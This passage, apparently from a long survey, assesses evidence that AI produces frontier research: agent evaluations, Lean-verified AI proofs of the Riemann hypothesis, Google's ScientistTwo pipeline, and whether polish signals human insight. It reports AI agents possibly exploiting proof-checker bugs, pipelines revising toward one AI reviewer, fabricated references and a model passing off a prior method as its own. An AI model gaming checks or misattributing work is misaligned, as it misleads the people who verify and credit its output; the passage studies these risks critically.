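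The objection is convincing for some of the failures. Control code could reject a paper that is too long, or prevent an agent from writing before it has explored for two days. Kirgis and colleagues set a 48-hour minimum for exploration but let a subagent overrule it. It is less clear that a stricter rule would have led the agents to spend the time on better experiments.

To test the objection, Kirgis and colleagues ran the detector question again with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for its models. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another model review the paper and then restarted the agent. This time the agent spent its full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left for a large test of the best one. The researchers report that the agent found a suitable real dataset, which was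 an improvement, but made no new contribution.

After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original scaffold. The model made broad changes based on a single case, although the scaffold was supposed to prevent that kind of overreaction to thin evidence. More reasoning did help, since in the pilot runs Claude Opus 4.8 had worked without extended reasoning, skimmed the literature and written papers that the researchers considered too poor to send to the reviewers.

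In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's co-authors, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI. They want researchers who disagree with them to join the core team in future evaluations. They also plan to repeat the test regularly with more papers, newer models and better scaffolds.

One of the models they want to use is Claude Fable 5. Kirgis and colleagues could not test its full abilities because Anthropic had deliberately limited it in advanced AI research. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, the model's result there understates its abilities. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier.

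Newer models still have difficulty in other tests. In *Into the Unknown*, not even GPT-6 Astra produced a submission that met all the conditions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on tasks from its own work.

A comparison in political science suggests that progress is uneven. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of the political scientist Jim Snyder, judging the choice of question separately from the study design. The newest models designed better studies than Snyder's but mostly failed to pick better questions. 杨 (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news article on the test, that GPT-6.2 Astra's designs won 93% of blind comparisons, compared with 9% for the much older GPT-4. But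 on questions, no OpenAI model won more than half of the comparisons, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model from any company that clearly beat Snyder.

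## Results that can be checked directly: proofs and measured gains

Comparisons between agents and people mostly rely on judges, who may be biased or wrong. Formal proofs and measured gains depend much less on judges, because a computer can verify every step of a proof and anyone with the code can rerun a program to see whether it beats an older one. These results best support the view that an AI system's output alone can show a frontier contribution.

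### Proofs from October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on roughly 9% of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours.

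The correct proofs are still valid even though 91% of the problems have no result. A sound proof checker won't accept a false theorem however many attempts are made, whereas a weak paper can get past reviewers by luck if it is tried often enough.

Many of the manuscripts had not gone through such a checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, reports that about 45% came with code in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

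Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day. The theorem implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space it takes to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

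On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), it also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a broader family of functions. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, whereas specialists often need months to check a major proof.

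### What a check in Lean establishes

In Lean, a theorem's statement and its proof are both written as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or how well it reads.

The kernel's approval is still not enough by itself. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four tests:

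1. The formal statement has to match what mathematicians mean. For the Riemann hypothesis, this was easy to settle. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement 16 months before the proof appeared, and it was already part of Mathlib, a library of Lean mathematics that experts check. Nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. This can take a powerful machine. To compile an earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic, which has 13 million lines, the writer of Xena needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
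3. The code has to prove that exact statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Without this test, a proof could cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion.
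4. The proof has to be valid, which means that the kernel must not have accepted a faulty step. Several other checkers, some by independent developers and in different programming languages, accepted the proof too.

The fourth test became more important in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had seen an agent do this only when someone asked it to, but he still built a new checker, con-leche, with Claude's help. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent.

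Even a checker like this could fail if the software that runs it had a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. The theorem could now be false only if several separately written programs had all wrongly accepted the same proof.

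### What the check leaves to people

No program can decide whether a formal statement is the one people intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone fixed the problem with zero by adding the condition c < a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, and the theorem follows in one line. Lean would correctly accept the proof, although the proof doesn't solve the problem that took mathematicians more than 350 years.

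By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have it in OpenAI's release (13%) does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but someone who read only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought so.

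Checking a formal statement can also take a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, formally requires more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's ability to prove theorems but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

Checking that a proof is correct does not explain it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that the Lean code therefore does not count as one.

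If a program proved the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis would be true whatever people called the program. Number theorists have published many results that assume the hypothesis, and they could then drop that assumption, which would change what specialists believe even before anyone understood the proof. Critics would still be right that something was missing, because mathematicians often learn more from the ideas in a proof than from the theorem itself.

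In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis about where the zeros of the zeta function can lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes a new habit of publishing Lean code first, as a time-stamp, and a proper explanation later.

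### Problems that the field had already ranked

Lean cannot measure importance, but the importance of the Riemann hypothesis was already recognized. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. A reader can therefore establish that the proof is new, correct and important without judging the writing or trusting the author. It is the clearest case of AI output that shows a frontier contribution.

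People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of very advanced AI, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a quotation in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This answers the objection to earlier results that AI might have solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, which would make its successes look more impressive than they were. The objection still has some force for OpenAI's October release, because those manuscripts cover only the problems where the model succeeded.

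Someone still has to judge the importance of most other problems. When AI began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI asked in *FrontierMath* whether the problems were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. It then compiled its own collection of open problems, which it grouped by significance using mathematicians' opinions, according to *About FrontierMath*.

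These proofs are therefore excellent evidence that AI can solve hard problems, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find problems worth solving, because mathematicians had already found these, in some cases more than a century earlier. A proof as long as Alpöge's must involve many smaller choices about what to prove first, and the system evidently made enough of them well. But those choices all served a fixed goal, like the experiments within a set task in Jaffe and Sherburn's study.

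Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August is a partial exception, because it produced a theorem nobody had asked for, about the share of zeros on the critical line. Anthropic describes this theorem as unexpected progress. But mathematicians had been trying to prove a larger share for decades, so the model did not have to discover that this was a worthwhile goal.

### Measured gains and how ScientistTwo produces them

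A measured gain can be almost as certain as a proof if anyone can calculate the score exactly. Google's AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects that score better than the best known ones, such as denser packings of shapes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems and matched it on 36. Gains in machine learning are less certain because the score can depend on the choice of data, the settings and luck.

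ScientistTwo, a research pipeline that Google presented in September 2026, aims to improve on published machine learning methods. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, gave it the problems and code from 107 papers that leading conferences had accepted. For each one, the pipeline works through six steps:

1. An agent lists the limitations of the published method. A second agent checks the list and asks for more if it looks too thin.
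2. Another agent proposes ways to overcome the limitations. A novelty checker scores each idea, and the pipeline sorts the ideas from most to least novel.
3. The pipeline reruns the published method on a small part of the benchmark and then tries its top ideas on the same part. A critic agent drops the ideas that do much worse, sends promising ones back for tuning, and passes the winners on to the full benchmark.
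4. An agent studies the successes and failures and writes improved ideas, which the pipeline tests along with the next ones on the original list. Once it has enough successes, or runs out of rounds, it picks the best. If no idea has worked by then, it gives up.
5. The pipeline runs ablation studies on the chosen method and may change it as a result.
6. The pipeline writes the paper and has an AI reviewer, ScholarPeer, score it. If the score is below 8 out of 10, it runs more experiments to answer the criticisms and revises the paper. A final reviewer can send the method itself back for more work.

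On average, one paper takes about two and a half days and costs $3,765.

### What it means to beat a published number

ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. Its average gain on those 86 was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few very large gains must have pulled up the average. The average was 13.9% for the NeurIPS papers and 3.8% for the ICLR papers, so it must have been about 35% for the rest, which came from ICML, another leading conference. Counting the other 21 problems as gains of zero lowers the overall average to about 20%.

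These percentages are hard to compare because a relative gain depends on the measure:

relative gain = (new score − old score) ÷ old score

If a new method raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, a paper can describe the improvement as a 2.2% relative gain in accuracy or a 20% reduction in errors, from 10% to 8%.

One of the pipeline's methods, DynaSpec-RAG, forecasts quantities such as temperatures and electricity use by looking up similar patterns in past data. Compared with the published method, it reduced the average squared error across seven datasets by 2.5% and the average absolute error by less than 0.2%. It was worse by both measures on the electricity data. The pipeline also raised the overall score of a method for making language models forget chosen information from 0.705 to 0.916, a gain of 30%, although another reported measure became much worse.

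The scores seem to be accurate. Nam and colleagues audited 49 finished papers and reproduced every reported score by running the code. Without agents to correct errors, 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from the code, 19 of 1,840 references were fabricated, and one solution broke the rules of its task. The agents discarded that solution and corrected the other papers, and the remaining 49 passed every check. This is a much better record than in *Into the Unknown*, though the audit covered only four kinds of fault.

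A reproducible score can still exaggerate an improvement. ScientistTwo picks its final method by comparing candidates on the full benchmark, then reports the winner's results on the same benchmark. Some winners will have been lucky, as with the post hoc selection that Luo and colleagues found. Luck could explain a gain of 1 or 2%, but probably not one of 30%.

Tuning may account for some of the gains too. The pipeline can adjust the settings of each new idea several times, while the published method keeps its original ones. Another system, AutoSOTA, which edits existing code to raise a single score, shows how much this can matter. On four ICLR papers that both systems improved, AutoSOTA gained 7.2% on average and ScientistTwo 3.8%, although AutoSOTA's overall median gain was lower, at 2.7% compared with 7.7%.

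Nam and colleagues examined AutoSOTA's changes to the ICLR papers and found that each altered at most a few lines of configuration and added no new component to the method. They take this as a sign that ScientistTwo is more inventive, which is probably true. But it also means a few changed settings can produce a larger gain than a new method, so the size of a gain is a poor guide to originality. A fairer test would spend as long tuning the published methods as the new ones.

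Beating a published result shows that a method works better than another on particular data and settings. That can be useful even if the method is not original. To count as a frontier contribution, the method would also have to be new and matter to specialists, for example because the gain carries over to other problems. ScientistTwo also starts with a lot of help, because human researchers had already found the problem, chosen the measure of success and written working code. Nam and colleagues hope that future versions will go beyond "local algorithmic refinements".

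### Revising for one reviewer and testing with another

Nam and colleagues used two AI reviewers. ScholarPeer, which two of them had helped to develop, guided the revisions. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer took no part in them, so its scores are a fairer test. For the 49 problems from ICML, the results were as follows, with the 64 original human papers for comparison:

| Papers | ScholarPeer: average score | ScholarPeer: accepted | Stanford: average score | Stanford: accepted |
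|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 5.2 | 46.9% | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| After one round of revision | 6.9 | 79.6% | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| After two rounds | 7.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 | 69.4% |
| Human papers | 6.9 | 79.7% | 6.1 | 96.9% |

Over the two rounds, ScholarPeer's average score rose by 2.4 points and Stanford's by 0.1. Almost all of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to ScholarPeer, the reviewer the pipeline optimized for.

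The acceptance rates are more favourable to the pipeline. The Stanford reviewer accepted 24 of the 49 first drafts and 34 of the final papers. A small change in scores can have this effect if many papers are near the borderline. But acceptance can't depend on the average score alone, because 76% of human papers from NeurIPS were accepted even though they averaged 5.5, slightly less than these first drafts. With only 49 papers, an increase of ten is barely large enough to rule out chance.

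The first round probably improved the papers. Both reviewers' scores rose, and the Stanford reviewer accepted 12 more papers, perhaps because the pipeline had added experiments. In the second round, ScholarPeer's average score rose another 0.7 points, but the Stanford reviewer gave slightly lower scores and accepted two fewer papers. Goodhart's law predicts this pattern when a system keeps revising for the same reviewer.

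Whether the AI papers or the human papers score higher depends on the reviewer. ScholarPeer scored the final AI papers higher than the human ones, 7.6 to 6.9, while the Stanford reviewer scored them lower, 5.7 to 6.1. The human papers had an advantage because they were ICML spotlights, among the best papers the conference accepted. The Stanford reviewer scored the AI papers about the same as ordinary accepted NeurIPS papers, 5.6 to 5.5.

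Nine experienced human reviewers also compared 33 of the AI papers with accepted human papers. On a scale where 3 means equal quality, the AI papers averaged 3.0 overall. They scored highest on the choice of baselines and benchmarks, at 3.5, and slightly below the human papers on the soundness of the method, at 2.9. These ratings are better evidence than either AI reviewer's scores. They suggest that ScientistTwo can write papers that roughly meet the standard of a leading conference, although committees often disagree about which papers meet it.

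## Does a polished paper show original human insight?

Human reviewers rated ScientistTwo's papers about as highly as accepted papers written by humans, although the pipeline had devised the new methods itself. If someone submitted such a paper under their own name, readers would have no obvious reason to doubt that the method was their idea. This matters whenever people use a paper to judge its author, as universities do in hiring and funders do in awarding grants.

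To count as original human insight, a judgement has to be the person's own, so accepting a model's suggestion is not enough. It has to be non-obvious, which excludes decisions any competent specialist would have made. The study's contribution also has to depend on it, which excludes clever remarks that never affected the work.

Dependence is the hardest of these conditions to pin down. Suppose a person gives a pipeline an excellent idea that the pipeline would have reached by itself an hour later. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, would give this person little credit. They measure what someone adds to a text beyond what a model writes when it knows only the task, much as a baseball statistic compares a player with a replacement that any team could easily hire. In one version of their method, a model lists the claims in a text, deletes more and more of them,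 and rebuilds the text from the rest. The deleting stops when the rebuilt text is no more surprising, to a model that knows only the task, than a text the model wrote unaided. The score is then

score = 1 − (claims left ÷ all claims)

Asking whether a model could have made the same judgement is a sensible way to test what a person adds to a pipeline, although an odd mistake can be as surprising as a good idea. It works less well as a definition of insight, because a judgement that someone made in 2024 would stop being an insight once a newer model could make it too. It is better to ask whether the project relied on the person's judgement and whether specialists at the time would have found it non-obvious.

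### New to the maker and new to history

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and she distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to whoever came up with it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody is known to have had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but a P-creative idea may already be known to others.

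Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, but the girl still deserves credit for imagination. Boden adds that she might deserve less if an adult had slipped some of the key ideas into a related conversation with her.

A frontier contribution has to be new to its field, so it needs something close to H-creativity. Judging a person's insight also requires knowing whether the idea was new to them and came from their own thinking. The two questions can have different answers, as four cases show:

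| Case | Is the idea new to history? | Did the person have an original insight? |
|---|---|---|
| A person supplies the key idea and a pipeline does the rest | Possibly | Yes, if the idea was non-obvious |
| A person supplies only a broad area | Possibly | Usually not |
| A pipeline rediscovers a known idea | No | No |
| A model produces a new idea that the person cannot explain | Yes | No, unless the person saw a value in it that others would have missed |

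If Don Swanson had thought of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome and left a pipeline to find the articles, plan the trial and write every sentence, the insight would still have been his. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted work in information theory, similarly notes that a largely AI-generated argument may depend on a crucial human step. It is harder to assign credit when a person and a model develop an idea in conversation, because the model may play the part of Boden's helpful adult. The person may not know afterwards who contributed what. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people often misremembered whether content had come from them or from an AI system, especially when they had mixed the two.

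A person who supplies only a broad area can still change the outcome completely, as one added sentence did in Fujimura's development runs. But a study also depends on its electricity supply, which is not an insight, so the choice of area must also be non-obvious to count as one. "Find something useful about circulation" would not qualify, while "Look for foods that make blood less viscous, and ask whether they help people with Raynaud's" already contains most of Swanson's idea. Instructions can fall anywhere between these two, so some cases will have no clear answer.

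A pipeline that rediscovers a known idea makes no frontier contribution, and if the person had no part in the idea, there is no human insight either. It can be hard to tell whether the idea was even new to the model. *Creative Priming* (2026) argues that the gap between new to the model and new to humanity is shrinking, because models absorb more and more of what people have written. This argument is convincing only if models reliably recognise what they have absorbed, and in Gupta and Pruthi's study a model presented the method of a 2023 paper as its own proposal under new names.

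A low bar for historical novelty can hide such cases. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models each propose 100 successive changes to a program that trains a small language model. They counted a proposal as historically novel unless the model's reasoning attributed it to a particular outside source and the change stayed within what that source supported. By this measure, 85 to 94% of the proposals were novel for the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read. But a model, like a person, can reuse an idea without naming its source, so these figures measure how rarely the models credited a source rather than how often their ideas were historically new.

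Claude's theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is the clearest example of a new idea without human insight. The staff member who asked for it supplied no mathematical idea. If they later learned to follow the proof and checked every step, they would gain understanding and perhaps do a useful service, but as *From Formulation to Articulation* points out, human checking does not change the origin of an argument. Imteyaz and colleagues draw a related distinction between owning the procedure, by prompting, reviewing and accepting, and being an author who could defend the substance.

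A person who cannot explain an idea may still have contributed something, since people can have good hunches they cannot justify. Recognising a good idea can also be an insight. Someone who picked fish oil from far down a program's list of possible links to Raynaud's, for a reason specialists had overlooked, would have made a real contribution, though approving the top item on the list would not count. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) suggests that as AI makes options plentiful, more of the human contribution may lie in evaluating, selecting, rejecting and redirecting them.

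### The argument from cheap polish

A finished paper could be identical, word for word, whether the key idea came from the person or the model. This suggests a simple argument:

1. A pipeline can produce a paper of high surface quality without any human insight.
2. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false.
3. Therefore, high surface quality now reveals little about whether the person who submitted a paper had an original insight.

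Pipelines can produce polished papers without human insight, so polish doesn't prove insight. It never did, because people have always been able to write well about very little. But it doesn't follow that polish is no longer useful evidence of insight. For that to be true, papers without human insight would have to be polished nearly as often as papers with it, which depends on how good the pipelines are and how many people use them.

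Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let I mean that the submitter had an original insight, and E that the paper is polished. The probability of insight after seeing the polish is

P(I given E) = P(E given I) × P(I) ÷ [P(E given I) × P(I) + P(E given not I) × (1 − P(I))]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 30% probability of insight. When polish takes a lot of effort, 80% of papers with an insight might have it, compared with 20% of those without. The probability then rises to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. If pipelines raise these shares to 90% and 80%, it rises only to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.56), or 33%. The same rule gives the probability of insight for an unpolished paper:

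| | Polished, with insight | Polished, without insight | Probability of insight if polished | Probability of insight if unpolished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish takes effort | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Polish is cheap | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Polish is almost universal | 99% | 95% | 31% | 8% |

The strength of the evidence from polish depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. This ratio falls from 4 in the first row to 1.125 in the second, and at a ratio of 1 polish would be no evidence.

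This loss of information can happen gradually. Suppose that a share a of authors without an insight use a pipeline that polishes 95% of its papers, while 20% of the others write a polished paper by themselves. Then

P(E given not I) = 0.2 × (1 − a) + 0.95 × a

If adoption (a) is 40%, half of the papers without an insight are polished. If 90% of the papers with an insight are polished, a polished paper has a 44% probability of containing one. At 80% adoption, that probability falls to 33% (second row of the table).

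Something similar seems to have happened in hiring. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Galdin and Silbert, who found that generative AI had made tailored job applications a weaker signal and left employers less able to identify the stronger workers. A good cover letter used to show some care and ability, but it shows less now that every applicant can produce one in a minute.

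Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that the length and quality of a paper's text "no longer separate good work from bad". *Rejoinder* (2026), from a discussion of peer review in machine learning, warns more cautiously that even elaborate derivations may no longer give the same evidence about a paper's contribution. Kostakos's argument needs support from elsewhere because it deliberately cites no sources.

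### When complex prose became a bad sign

The best evidence comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, dated between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI use, they compared the words in abstracts from before 2023 with those in GPT-3.5 rewrites of the same abstracts, then looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

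They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A lower score means harder text, so they reversed the sign to measure complexity. As a proxy for merit, they recorded whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

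Among preprints without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely to be. Kusumegi and colleagues found this reversal in all three collections, and also when they measured syllables per word, certain kinds of clause or promotional language instead. They found the same pattern in 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, using reviewers' scores as the measure of merit.

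Complex prose had been weak evidence of a paper's merit, but it became weak evidence against merit if the reader knew the author had used AI. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI writing often disguises weak work. Another explanation that fits is that authors who leave most of the writing to a model may get the most complex text and may also have put the least work into the study. Complexity would then mainly indicate how much the author had delegated.

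The study has other limits. It did not measure insight or establish that AI use caused the change. Its detection method can miss authors who edit AI text heavily, and counting publication within about 18 months favours fields with fast journals. All the data predate the current generation of models. Still, the study shows that within a couple of years a feature of prose can stop indicating what it once did, or come to indicate the opposite. This makes it more plausible that polish is weak evidence of insight now that it is easy to produce.

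Polished English was a partly unfair signal of insight, because it also reflected who had grown up speaking the language. After adopting AI, authors with Asian names working in Asia increased their output by 43 to 89%, compared with 24 to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If some of the authors in Asia had good ideas that they previously struggled to express, AI made insightful papers more polished too. This is why the made-up share of insightful papers that are polished rises from 80 to 90% in the example.

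Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) provide more recent figures in *More Versus Better*, which analyses the 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* between January 2021 and February 2026. Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and heavily AI-generated ones accounted for nearly all of the increase. The text also became harder to read, with the Flesch score falling by 1.28 standard deviations over five years. Gartenberg and colleagues treat this as a decline in writing quality, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues use the same index to measure complexity and regard complex text as polished. Both groups agree that AI made the text harder to read and that such papers did badly in review. *Organization Science* rejected almost all of the heavily AI-written submissions.

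A surge in submissions can also lower the probability that an unread paper contains an original insight. If 30 of 100 papers have one and 42 more papers arrive without one, the probability falls from 30% to 21%. If 90% of the papers with an insight and 80% of the rest are polished, a polished paper now has a 23% probability of containing one, which is still below the original 30% for an unread paper. The real share of additional submissions with an original insight is unknown.

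Both studies detect AI use in the writing, which doesn't establish that an automated pipeline did the research. An author may have done all the research and used a model only to translate the paper.

### How well the argument survives objections

Pipelines often fail to produce the polish that the argument assumes. Reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents' papers low marks for clarity, and the rejections at *Organization Science* suggest that editors still notice a lot of bad AI writing. For now, a very well-written paper is some evidence that a person took care over it. But a submitter can generate many drafts and discard the bad ones. If only one draft in ten is well written, 24 attempts have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.9²⁴) of producing at least one good draft. The submitter can then pick it out by reading carefully, without any insight into the research.

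Poor quality still counts against a paper, because if polish raises the probability of insight at all, its absence must lower it. In the last row of the table, where nearly every paper is polished, polish raises the probability by only one percentage point, while its absence lowers it from 30% to 8%. So Kostakos goes too far in suggesting that the writing no longer separates good work from bad. Awkward English may come from a careful author who avoids AI, but contradictory numbers are a bad sign whoever wrote the paper. Many integrity failures, however, are visible only in the code and logs.

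Polish could also stay informative if better researchers use the new tools better. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, study a model in which a journal accepts a paper with probability

e × (π₀ + s₁x + s₂y)

Here x is the author's effort on substance and y the effort on presentation, e is how much expert assessment the journal provides, π₀ is a fixed starting value, and s₁ and s₂ are the weights reviewers give to substance and presentation. If all the papers are genuine and more capable authors also present their work better, a sensible reviewer gives presentation the same weight or more as polish becomes easier to produce.

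This result is a good reason not to assume that polish is worthless when it is easy to produce. But it concerns a pool of genuine papers, and pipelines add papers of other kinds. Rewarding polish also changes what authors do. In the same model, a journal encourages more substantive work than a service that only checks technical validity if s₂ ÷ s₁ stays below a certain threshold. That threshold falls when polish becomes easier to produce and competition for research resources stays the same. It therefore becomes more valuable to have reviewers ignore presentation, even though this discards some information. Such a rule would change real decisions, because economists in an experiment that Bichler and Gopal cite gave working papers higher ratings after language editing, perhaps partly because the contribution was easier to see.

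A person's insight may lie in framing the problem, which measures of AI-written text can't detect. Kostakos thinks human judgement is most valuable in deciding what is worth pursuing. Hall and Myers's comparison gives some support to this, since the newest models were better at designing studies than at picking questions. An important, unexpected question may therefore still be modest evidence that a person chose it. That evidence comes from the paper's content rather than its polish, because a fluent introduction would read the same if a model had proposed the question. One of the models Hall and Myers tested did pick better questions than the human scholar.

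It would be unfair to dismiss a pipeline's ideas because they combine existing ones, since people do this too. Boden distinguishes three routes to a creative idea:

- combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system
- exploring an established style of thinking to find possibilities that nobody had noticed
- changing the style itself, so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible

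Boden counts all three as creative, although a combination must have some point. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's combined known findings. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science? (2026)* reports that research using AI as a tool is associated with more novelty of this kind, but less strongly with new phrases, a rough sign of new concepts. The association was stronger for research that adapted AI to its own needs.

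Because machines can make original combinations of ideas, such a combination is weaker evidence of human insight than it would be if they could only rearrange text. A reader who recognises a good new idea still has to find out where it came from.

The value of a result does not depend on its source. A compound that kills leukaemia cells does so whether a chemist or a model suggested it, and a correct theorem is just as useful to other mathematicians whatever its source. This is a good reason to judge contributions without asking who made them. But a university may want to know whether a candidate will have good ideas in the next job, and a funder may be deciding whom to trust with an open-ended grant. Both are trying to learn about a person, so they need to know where the ideas came from.

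### The claim that survives

When capable pipelines are widely available and a reader knows nothing about how a paper was produced, its polish should only slightly raise their estimate of the chance that the submitter had an original insight. This narrow claim survives the objections, but it is false that polished papers contain no human insight or that a paper's quality no longer matters.

This applies to prose, citations, structure and apparent consistency, but not to everything in the paper. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in peer reviews in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*. They trained programs to tell whether the point in a sentence came from a human reviewer, a language model or both. The programs' F1 scores fell from about 90% to about 60% when a model rewrote the AI-written sentences to remove stylistic clues, so much of their apparent success had come from the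 wording. The content also differed, with 28.0% of human points bringing in outside knowledge, compared with 2.7% of the models' points, and 28.9% bringing in independent judgement, compared with 11.1%. The human reviews came mostly from machine learning conferences before 2022, and current models may do better.

Even the content of a single document is uncertain evidence of who produced it. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) tested whether a model could tell research proposals by pairs of people from proposals by a person and an AI system. The two groups differed systematically across the 70 proposals, but they overlapped too much for the origin of any one proposal to be identified reliably.

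The claim also depends on when and in what field someone did the work. A polished paper from 2015 is as much evidence of its author's ability as it ever was, because no pipeline could have written it. The same is partly true today in fields where pipelines still write badly. In machine learning, a pipeline can choose the question, run the experiment and write the paper for a few dollars, so a reader will learn very little from how well a paper reads about whether its author had the idea.

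## Evidence that can show who contributed the idea

To find out who had the idea behind a paper, a reader has to look beyond the paper. Logs, signed statements and interviews can all help, but the easier they would be to produce without having had the idea, the less they prove. A paper's polish is also weak evidence when it takes little effort to produce.

Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a kind of case in which it is hard to tell who contributed the idea. After hundreds or thousands of prompts, a model produces what looks like a proof of a new theorem. A person chose the problem, wrote the prompts, guided the search and selected the final argument, while the model generated the mathematics. The decisive idea could have come from any of the person's choices or from none of them.

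### Records of prompts, plans and rejected ideas

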